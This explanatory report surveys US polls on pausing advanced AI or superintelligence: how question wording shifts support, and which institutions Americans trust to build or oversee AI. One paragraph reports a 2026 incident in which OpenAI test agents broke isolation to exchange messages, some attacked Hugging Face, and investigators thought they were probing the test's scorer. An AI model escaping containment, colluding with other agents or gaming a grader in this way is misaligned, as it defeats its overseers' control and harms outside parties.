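# Public and political support for pausing advanced AI, and trust in the bodies that might control it

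## What a pause would involve and how polls measure support for one

A pause on advanced AI is a temporary halt to developing systems above some level of capability. It would end once a stated condition is met, such as proof that the next systems are safe. Advanced AI here means the most capable systems at a given time and any that surpass them. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Researchers and campaigners have argued for halts at both levels since 2023, and pollsters, mostly in the United States, regularly find majority support for some version of a pause. The same publics place little trust in governments or AI companies, which is a problem because someone would have to enforce a pause.

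### How the demand entered politics

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The halt was to be "public and verifiable", but Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify it. Other AI development could continue. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

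The institute released a much shorter text on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), listed an unusual mix of early supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Polls have a role in the proposal itself, since someone would have to establish that the public buy-in exists.

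In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, while testing how well they could exploit flaws in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI had invited the team, set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. News coverage such as *OpenAI, independent firms publish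 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) presented the episode to general readers as a story of agents escaping their maker's control. Employees of AI companies also published their own letter in 2026.

It is hard to say how much any of these events moved opinion. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI when they reviewed the field in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*.

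### Pause, slowdown, ban and centralisation

The 2023 letter proposed a clear example of a pause, with a threshold, a minimum length and a task to finish before work resumed. In a slowdown, development continues more slowly. The letter quoted an example from OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models. Under such a limit, each model could still be larger than the last. If the aim is only for advanced AI to arrive later, "delay" is the better word.

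A ban has no planned end. Many countries' laws against cloning human beings are bans in this sense, although the 2023 signatories listed cloning among the technologies on which society had "hit pause". The measure proposed in the 2025 statement would end when two conditions were met, so by the definition used here it is a pause on superintelligence, though possibly a very long one. Its signatories disagree about what it asks for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Hardin that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. Survey respondents, who see similar proposals for only a few seconds, will probably interpret them in different ways too.

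Support for a pause can appear higher or lower depending on a poll's wording and on what exactly would stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 US adults by the polling firm YouGov on 16–18 September 2026, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, but that people wanted to slow it down. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, released with the 2025 statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. These results are compatible because the first concerns AI as a whole, including the medical uses that many respondents hope for, while the second concerns a kind of system that does not yet exist.

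Centralisation means placing the development or operation of the most powerful AI in one body or very few. For example, a treaty could allow only a single international laboratory to train the largest models. Such a laboratory could work slowly or quickly, so support for centralisation does not imply support for a pause. A person can also want a pause but fear the inspectorate needed to enforce it.

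### Who would build, oversee and enforce

Several kinds of body could hold the power to build advanced AI or to stop it. Companies build it today. A national government could license them, inspect them or run its own project. In a public-private partnership, government and companies share control. A multinational partnership, run jointly by several states, might build systems, as the CERN laboratory builds particle accelerators, or only inspect them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear sites. Not all polls offer the option that nobody should hold this power.

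Polls often combine three separate questions: who should build advanced AI, who should oversee it and who could enforce a halt. CBS News, for example, reported that Americans want companies and the government to share responsibility for "containing and managing" AI. Respondents who hold this view may want companies to build AI and officials to inspect it, or they may want joint control of everything. Under the 2023 signatories' proposal, companies would still build AI, independent experts would audit it, and governments would step in if the companies failed to halt.

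The format of the question also affects the answers. In an October 2022 survey of several countries, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 67% thought that government and existing regulators should regulate AI, 67% favoured an independent AI regulator, 64% favoured regulation by industry and 70% favoured co-regulation. People could evidently endorse more than one option, so the figures show which arrangements they would accept but give little indication of which they would choose. In July 2023, US voters who had read arguments for both sides were asked to weigh international against national regulation, and they preferred international regulation by 41% to 24%. These results don't show whether people believe that a halt would hold. In another survey in the review by Dreksler and colleagues, 58% of UK adults doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety.

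### Competence and good intentions

Institutional trust is the expectation that a body will be able and willing to act in the public interest. Surveys often ask about "trust" or "confidence" without separating ability from willingness, though Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that such a question may measure a body's perceived reliability, integrity or competence. A leading AI company employs people who understand its models better than any official does, but it makes money by selling those models, and its critics doubt that it would stop if stopping were expensive. A regulator with a public mandate but hardly any engineers has more reason to act in the public interest but less ability to do so.

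American opinion in 2023 roughly followed this division. In July of that year, 82% of US voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves, which is mainly a judgement about motives. In the same year, 63% of the US public said that government regulators lack an adequate understanding of emerging technologies, which is a judgement about ability. A government can hire engineers to improve its understanding, but a company whose motives are distrusted needs somebody else to hold it to account. The Hugging Face incident makes the division less clear. A highly skilled company failed to keep its own agents inside a test, which gives people who distrust AI companies grounds for doubting their competence too.

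### How to read a poll

Polls differ in how they recruit respondents. In a probability panel, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. In an opt-in panel, people volunteer, often for small rewards. Opt-in polling is cheaper and far more common in this field. Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information for 112 studies from 2014 to 2023. Only 18% of these used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

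Pollsters usually adjust for an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. If graduates make up half of a sample but a third of the population, the pollster gives each graduate's answers less weight. YouGov, whose panel consists of volunteers, weighted the CBS News sample by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting can only correct for traits that the pollster has measured. If people who enjoy online surveys are also more at ease with technology, the weighted sample may still include too many people who are at ease with it.

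The margin of error shows how far a poll's result might be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a result near 50% in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is about 0.98/√*n*. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted on 24–28 September 2026 through a probability panel. The formula gives a margin of 2.1 points, but the published margin is 2.9, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,140 people. Weighting and panel design account for gaps of this kind. A smaller margin does not prove that a poll is better. CBS News gave a margin of 2.5 points for its slightly smaller sample of volunteers.

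In the AP-NORC survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Sampling error could not plausibly account for that majority. The majority among Republicans, 54% of whom said "too quickly", is less certain. If they made up about a third of the sample, their margin of error would be about five points, and the true share could be below half.

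A larger sample does not reduce errors caused by a question's wording. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer offers, which inflates support in agree/disagree items, where respondents judge one statement without seeing a rival policy. This tendency may have raised the 82% who agreed that executives cannot be trusted. But in the October 2022 survey, 71% *disagreed* with the statement that AI regulation is not needed, and the tendency to agree would, if anything, have lowered that figure.

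A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated alternatives, so they cannot simply agree with a proposal. But it can make people who like none of the options appear to prefer one. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% chose the option of saying that neither could be trusted to do a good job. Without that option, much of this distrust would have been counted as support for one of the parties.

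Some poll respondents form their opinions on the spot. Few people have a settled view on the conditions for lifting a moratorium on superintelligence, for example, but those without one can still base an answer on the question's wording. Dreksler and colleagues found that many surveys assume familiarity with AI when they could measure it. They also advise readers to check the full results before accepting a sponsor's summary. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said of its 2025 poll that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95% could include people with no opinion and people who want light rules and development at full speed.

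Polls need separate questions to measure salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that, after the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet in the exit polls behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The two figures cover slightly different subjects and use different tests, since a major factor in someone's vote need not be the main reason for it.

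### From majorities to votes

Political support shows in votes cast, in legislators who sponsor bills and in laws that pass, so a majority in a poll is not yet political support. People who answer a poll risk nothing, but a member of Congress who signs on to a bill like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has to reckon with opponents who may care more than the majority does. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates of both parties in the midterms.

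Surveys are a poor guide to how that contest will go, because researchers have mostly asked what people believe. Only 7% of the questions that Dreksler and colleagues analysed concerned behaviour. Ballots are better evidence. By Mills's count, the side opposing data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026. But Americans had also complained about electricity bills and water use, so a vote against a nearby data centre is not necessarily a vote to pause AI.

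## How support for a pause changes with the wording: a June 2026 survey of US voters

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank, asked US voters about a temporary halt on building more powerful AI. Voters preferred a halt to no regulation by a wide margin, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to a halt by three to one. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of every question, which helps to explain the difference.

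The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The respondents came from opt-in web panels. AIPI weighted their answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The margin of error is 4.2 points. According to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI's report on the survey, YouGov repeated a set of AIPI's questions in 2023 with identical wording and got similar results. This gives some reassurance about the panels, but because the wording was the same, the comparison doesn't show whether it affected the answers.

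AIPI both polls and campaigns on AI policy. In a 2023 statement published by Vox, its executive director, Daniel Colson, said society must choose "what risks we are willing to endure" for the sake of technological progress. AIPI's 2026 report presents mandatory standards as what voters want, so the wording of that option deserves the closest reading.

### A halt against two alternatives

The halt that AIPI called a "ban" was temporary. Building AI systems more powerful than existing ones would be "made illegal for the time being", and companies could build them only after "more research has been conducted to prove that these systems would be safe". This is a pause by the definition used here, and a strict one, because it would stop the next ordinary improvement on today's best models as well as superintelligence.

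The "no regulation" option would impose no regulatory requirements on AI systems and leave users fully responsible for illegal activity. The "regulatory guardrails" option would legally require companies to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. These models would need built-in protections against the gravest dangers. The question's two examples were people using AI to make biological weapons and AI "evading human control".

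AIPI offered these options two at a time. The table gives the percentages for each pair in the order the options are named. The remaining respondents were not sure.

| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Guardrails or ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |

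A voter who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least would consistently pick the ban in the top row and reject it in the bottom one. At least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) chose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation, which is two-thirds of the 63% who chose it in the top row. This minimum assumes that everyone who chose the ban over guardrails also chose it over no regulation. Only 13% of voters answered "not sure" when guardrails were on offer, so at least 29% (42 minus 13) must have moved from the ban to guardrails.

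AIPI calls partisan differences "negligible" and reports that the widest gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls. The parties do agree closely on guardrails, but they agree much less on a ban. In the toplines, Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose the ban over no regulation. Far more Republicans chose the ban than rejected it, but their subsample of about 340 people has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so it is not certain that most Republicans would choose a ban even over no regulation.

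### Agreement that companies should wait

In the same survey, 82% agreed that "AI companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until the companies can demonstrate control over them, and only 8% disagreed. This sounds like support for a pause, which seems inconsistent with only 21% choosing the ban over guardrails.

One difference is the threshold, since a voter could want companies to keep improving today's models and still want them to stop before they reach human-level intelligence. Guardrails may also look like a way to meet the condition. Under AIPI's description, models would have to include protections against evading human control, so someone who insists on control could reasonably choose guardrails and agree with the 82%. The statement also doesn't mention the law, and a person can think that companies should hold back without wanting the government to make them.

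The agree/disagree format probably raised the figure as well. In the published order, the item follows a statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. That statement presents a disputed claim as fact and adds a demand, so it is unclear which part the 84% who agreed were endorsing. AIPI says its questionnaire contained no "advocacy-push items", which is hard to reconcile with this wording.

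But the tendency to agree has limits. A fortnight earlier, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens whether they agreed that everyone on earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. People will reject a statement about AI that they find too extreme, so the tendency to agree is unlikely to explain the whole 82%.

### What a politician could claim

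A senator who wants a halt could accurately say that voters would rather stop the development of more powerful AI than leave AI unregulated. But saying that 63% of voters want a ban would be misleading, because many of them choose guardrails instead when that option is offered.

Voters preferred mandatory standards to a halt by three to one. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of voters reject a halt, because they had to choose between the two options, and many of the 66% who chose standards might accept either. Only 8% of voters preferred no regulation to guardrails, so the results give little support to opponents of a halt who also dislike mandatory standards.

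The 82% result is evidence that voters support the principle that companies should show they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it, but not that they support a particular bill. AIPI did not ask who should judge the demonstration, what would count as control, or what should happen to a company that went ahead anyway.

### Guardrails that are assumed to work

The choice AIPI offered between guardrails and a ban leaves out the main disagreement between supporters of each. Most advocates of a halt don't object to guardrails, but doubt that anyone knows how to build ones that would keep a much more capable system under control. AIPI's own report arguing for regulation calls this "an unsolved problem". But respondents read that guardrails would address the risk of AI evading human control, and had no reason to think this might be impossible. The description of the ban named no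 danger that it would prevent.

A voter who chose mandatory guardrails could have had either of two rules in mind for a company that cannot meet the standard. The company might be barred from building the model, in which case the guardrails could turn into a halt, or it might be allowed to go ahead, in which case they offer less protection than the description suggests.

These three questions also include no objections, although AIPI reports that it paired most options with their strongest one. Respondents did not read that a halt might delay new medicines, or that companies might find ways around the standards. In several other questions, AIPI gave arguments from both sides. Respondents supported required safety tests before release by 71% to 13% after reading that such tests would slow innovation and give the government too much control. They supported shared international safety standards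 by 55% to 26% after reading a warning about slower progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". That objection applies more strongly to a halt than to shared standards, so support for the ban might well have been below 63% if respondents had read it.

In the same survey, voters were asked which goal mattered more in AI policy. 71% chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining America's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. The first option combined two aims, and a voter who cares only about keeping the technology out of enemy hands might be happy for nobody to build more of it. An opponent of a pause could still present the 71% as a mandate to stay ahead of China.

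### The same test with data centres

AIPI repeated the exercise with data centres, the buildings that house the computers companies use to train and run AI. This time it used the same wording for the ban in both questions: "new data centers would not be allowed to be built in your community".

When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow data centres, when the alternative included guardrails on the AI systems. The guardrails could include safety requirements, transparency rules and help for workers who need retraining.

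Opposition to local data centres fell by 19 points when guardrails were on offer, a large fall for an option whose wording did not change. Support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by 42 points. About two-thirds of the opposition to local data centres remained, compared with about one-third of the opposition to more powerful AI. One likely reason is that guardrails that prevent a model from helping to make bioweapons do not lower electricity bills or save water for people living near data centres.

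The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) claimed in a press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), that a data centre with guardrails draws "majority support". Only 47% of respondents chose it over the ban, and its lead was only just larger than chance could explain. Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%. AIPI also reported that large majorities in both parties would accept a data centre built with guardrails, but the only alternative in that question was a data centre *without* guardrails. Respondents who wanted no data centre had to choose one anyway or say that they were not sure.

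In their poll of 29 May–1 June, the Economist and YouGov asked more simply whether people would support or oppose a new data centre in their community. They found 60% opposed and 24% in favour. This is close to AIPI's result when the alternative was data centres without rules, though AIPI polled likely voters rather than adult citizens. Many people who are asked simply about a data centre may be picturing one without special rules on AI.

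### When the poll offers only one proposal

A respondent who sees a single proposal still has to compare it with something, most obviously how things are now. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. If people compare a pause with a present they consider underregulated, its support in a single-proposal question should resemble the ban's 63% to 17% result against no regulation.

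Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 US adults that the polling company ran and paid for itself between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. 67% favoured the idea, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. A little over half of the supporters were strongly in favour.

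Verasight mentioned experts who support a pause and none who oppose one, which may have increased support. The condition for ending the pause matters more. Verasight's pause would last "until stronger regulations are in place", whereas AIPI's ban would last until research had proved more powerful systems safe. A voter who prefers guardrails to a ban can support Verasight's pause because it would lead to guardrails. So the 67% who backed a pause in 2025 and the 66% who chose guardrails over a ban in 2026 could include many of the same kinds of people.

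Leaving out a "not sure" option tends to produce larger majorities still. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults with a margin of 2.8 points, 81% supported giving the federal government the authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. This is closer to an enforcement power than anything in AIPI's pairings, but respondents had to choose a side. Verasight also tested the effect of naming a sponsor. Support for a plan to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund was 64% when the plan was attributed to Senator Bernie Sanders and 69% when it was attributed only to "a Senator". About 840 people saw each version, so chance could account for the gap, and an unpopular or divisive sponsor might lower support by a few points or not at all.

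### Why "too fast" is not a vote for a pause

The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens on 9–11 May 2026 about the pace of AI progress. Of these, 71% said it was too fast, 27% said it was right and 2% said it was too slow, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. People who want a pause often cite results like this one, and very few Americans do want AI to speed up.

The question is about a feeling, though, and mentions no policy. People who answer "too fast" might want a halt, a slowdown, more time for schools and employers to adapt, or just fewer chatbots in their work software. The question also covers all AI, whereas a pause would apply only to the most capable systems.

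Other answers in the poll make it harder to read "too fast" as a policy preference. YouGov (2026) found that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. But the younger group was more likely to worry that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on. The two groups may want protection from different things, and a halt on frontier models would do little to protect jobs that existing software can already do.

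Even the 71% depends partly on the format, because the pollsters offered no "don't know" option. Three weeks later, the Economist and YouGov asked whether AI was advancing "too quickly or too slowly" and this time included that option. "Too quickly" was chosen by 65% and "don't know" by 12%. Among those who gave an opinion, 74% chose "too quickly", slightly more than in May. The overall figure was therefore probably lower because people without a view could now say so, not because the public had become less worried about AI.

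Asking about the pace of AI development gets a little closer to policy. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for AIPI, 72% wanted to slow development down and 8% wanted to speed it up, Vox reported. Companies could continue to build more powerful systems during a slowdown.

### A question reworded in 2023

Researchers noticed that wording mattered soon after the open letter of March 2023. On 3 April YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It began the question by telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, and cited the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Even respondents who knew nothing else about the subject therefore heard about these fears before they answered.

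The think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) ran its own version that April to see whether support would hold with a more neutral question. YouGov had tested three wordings and found 58–61% in favour of a pause and 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and briefly described the opposing view of other technology leaders. It made these changes to reduce demand effects, the pressure respondents feel to give the answer a question seems to invite. Support fell to 51%, while 25% were opposed, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

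The researchers thought that their more neutral wording might explain the lower support, but their methods also differed. They recruited 2,444 usable respondents through Prolific, an online pool of study participants, then estimated national opinion with a statistical model that predicts each demographic group's answers and weights them by the group's share of the population. One of YouGov's three wordings had already included a short statement of opposition, and 60% of respondents still supported a pause, while 21% opposed it. Among people who took a side, that is 74% in favour, compared with 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Presenting the other side may have reduced support for a pause, but more people still supported it than opposed it.

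These changes are small compared with those in AIPI's survey. The more neutral question was associated with a drop in support of seven to ten points in 2023. In 2026, support for a ban fell by 42 points when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. Readers have good reason to check a pause poll for loaded language, and even more reason to check whether it leaves out an alternative such as guardrails.

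### Rejecting no rules, or wanting to stop

AIPI writes that support for a ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The results fit this interpretation well, since 78% chose guardrails over no regulation but 63% chose a ban over no regulation. A sizeable group therefore wants rules but hesitates to endorse a halt, even when the only alternative is no regulation. Annenberg, a university centre, also found that most people think there is too little regulation, which is consistent with AIPI's interpretation.

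The other reading is that many voters do want to stop dangerous development, but prefer guardrails because they seem to provide the same safety with fewer drawbacks. A voter who believes that guardrails will keep AI under control has little reason to want a ban, but might favor one again if they stopped believing it. This reading better explains why 82% want companies to demonstrate control before building smarter-than-human systems, and why 64% in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll wanted nobody to build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. There is also evidence that views on a pause are more than noise. In the Rethink Priorities poll, people who expected more harm from AI, or thought it more likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, were more likely to support a pause.

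AIPI's pairings can't separate these readings, because under either one a ban would beat no regulation and lose to guardrails. In a better test, pollsters would tell a random subset of respondents that experts disagree about whether the guardrails would work, then offer everyone the same choice. Pollsters could also ask people who prefer guardrails what should happen if a company cannot show that its next model is controllable.

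AIPI's own reading seems the better one for a halt at the level of today's systems. When voters could also choose guardrails, under which development could continue, at least two-thirds of the ban's supporters stopped choosing it, and at least 46% of all its supporters switched to guardrails. The question is more open for smarter-than-human systems, because AIPI never asked voters to choose between guardrails and a halt at that higher threshold.

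Many voters may not have a fixed ranking of these policies. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. People who spend so little time on the subject can be quite sure that they dislike the status quo but much less sure what should replace it. Their confidence in guardrails may also be weak. AIPI asked its questions before the Hugging Face attack, and voters could now choose differently between guardrails and a ban.

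## Which institutions Americans would let decide: surveys from 2018 and 2025

Guardrails and a halt both need someone to judge when an AI system is safe enough to build. In June 2018, almost five years before the open letter that called for a pause, YouGov asked 2,000 US adults how much confidence they had in many institutions that might develop or manage AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported low to moderate trust in nearly all of them. Trust was highest in university researchers, at 50%, followed by the US military, at 49%.

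International scientific organisations came first in a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute that asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Scientists ranked above civilian government in 2018 and above AI companies in 2025. It is less clear whether scientists would keep this trust if they had the power to stop a company.

### Who should build AI and who should manage it

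Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, asked people how confident they were in institutions "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" and, in a separate question, to manage its development and use. Each respondent rated five randomly chosen institutions per question, so about 600 to 830 people rated each one. The margins of error are therefore three to four points, before accounting for weighting.

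The table uses the figures in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. It shows the percentage of people with "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence. A dash means the researchers did not ask.

| Institution | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50 | – |
| US military | 49 | – |
| Tech companies in general | 44 | 42 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 38 |
| Intergovernmental research body (e.g. CERN) | 41 | 37 |
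| Amazon | 40 | 35 |
| Non-profit (e.g. OpenAI) | 40 | – |
| Google | 39 | 33 |
| Apple | 37 | 33 |
| US civilian government | 30 | – |
| NATO | 30 | – |
| Facebook | 19 | 21 |
| Partnership on AI | – | 39 |
| Scientific association (e.g. AAAI) | – | 38 |
| United Nations | – | 29 |
| US federal government | – | 27 |
| US state governments | – | 27 |

Respondents rated universities and the military only as developers of AI, so these scores don't show whether people would want either to regulate it. Summaries tend to lose this difference between developing and managing AI. The executive summary from the Center for the Governance of AI combines the two questions because the results were similar. MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don’t trust anyone to do it* did say which bodies led on each task, but also reported that none had more than 50% of respondents' trust "to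 develop and manage AI responsibly", as if respondents had answered a single question.

Of the seven bodies on both lists, six scored lower for managing AI than for developing it, but most of these gaps are small enough to be chance. Tech companies' 15-point lead over the federal government as managers of AI is too large to be chance. They had this lead even though people presumably knew that companies would be managing their own products.

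Confidence also varied within government, and was almost 20 points higher for the military than for the civilian government. Among international bodies, 41% of respondents had confidence in one like CERN and 30% in NATO. Zhang and Dafoe asked about CERN because some policy researchers had proposed a politically neutral AI laboratory modelled on it. About a fifth of respondents had no opinion on each body. Among those with an opinion, 51% had confidence in a body like CERN, about the same as for tech companies, and 38% had confidence in NATO.

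People had much less confidence in Facebook than in the other companies, and 41% had none at all. The survey took place a few weeks after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data, announced its closure. But Zhang and Dafoe had also found unusually low confidence in Facebook in a July 2017 pilot, before the scandal.

Many respondents had probably never considered who should control AI, and so relied on their general opinion of each institution. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) cited a 2016 survey in which large majorities had confidence in scientists and the military, while 73% had little or none in elected officials. It also cited another survey, in which half of Americans did not know or would not say who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed.

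These 2018 ratings are a starting point. The survey introduced AI with examples such as blocking spam and recommending films, so respondents had little reason to picture systems that might exceed human ability. OpenAI was still a non-profit, and respondents who hovered over its name read that it sought "to develop safe AI". In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" structure to attract investment. University researchers, who received the highest ratings, no longer build the most capable systems.

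Zhang and Dafoe also found that people who trusted companies, international bodies or the US government more were no keener on developing AI. In earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, people who trusted the institutions in charge had been more accepting of the technology. The AI result came from an analysis that Zhang and Dafoe had not planned in advance, so it is weak evidence against a link.

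### What machine-learning researchers thought

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in September and October 2019, and published the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. They asked respondents to suppose that an organisation was "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and to rate their trust in it from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal).

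Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies both averaged above 2, the score for a fair amount of trust. The European Union averaged 1.98, the Partnership on AI (a consortium of companies, academics and civil-society groups) 1.89, and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, less than half the public's 2018 average of 1.56.

This question is closer to what a pause would involve, because respondents had to imagine each body with real influence. But the researchers were partly rating themselves, since the example of a scientific association was AAAI, a society for people who study AI. People outside the field might trust it less. The response rate was 17%, so those who answered may also have been unusually interested in governance.

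The disagreement over the military would matter if a government took over advanced AI. A president could cite public confidence in the armed forces, but the project would also need researchers. In the same survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Researchers objected far less to military logistics, so they might accept a defence project with a narrow purpose.

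### The Future of Life Institute's survey in 2025

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reached people by text message and through an online panel, weighted the results, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute, which campaigns for a halt, released the results three days before its 2025 statement on superintelligence.

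Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of advanced AI. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to this report's definition of superintelligence. Respondents also rated lists of benefits and risks for each. The lists were about equally long, but the risks included human extinction. In the published order, these questions came before the policy questions, so they may have made some people more cautious.

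In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. People rated each approach separately, so at least 37% must have supported both. The results don't show how many would still choose a pause if they could have only one of the two. In AIPI's 2026 survey, support for a pause fell sharply when people had to choose.

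Some respondents also appear to have supported conflicting approaches. Among those who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. Even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach in that group, so at least a few must have supported both.

A different question in the survey also produced a figure of 64%, which the institute publicised with its statement on superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Nearly half of that 64% therefore want a ban with no planned end, and proof of safety might not satisfy them. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% wanted to wait.

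The survey then turned to who should determine "whether and how" to develop advanced AI. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the order was the same for expert-level and superhuman systems:

1. international scientific organisations
2. national government regulatory agencies
3. independent scientific organisations
4. the technology companies developing the AI

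National agencies were a very close second. The institute reports that around half of adults favoured scientific organisations, counting international and independent ones together, so neither kind had a clear majority alone. The question also merges tasks that the 2018 survey kept separate, since a body that determines "whether and how" might build AI itself or only set the conditions for a halt.

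The low ranking of the companies fits other polling. The institute cites a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, in which 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2018, 43% had little or no confidence in tech companies to develop AI in the public's interest. Trust has probably fallen, but the questions differ too much to say by how much.

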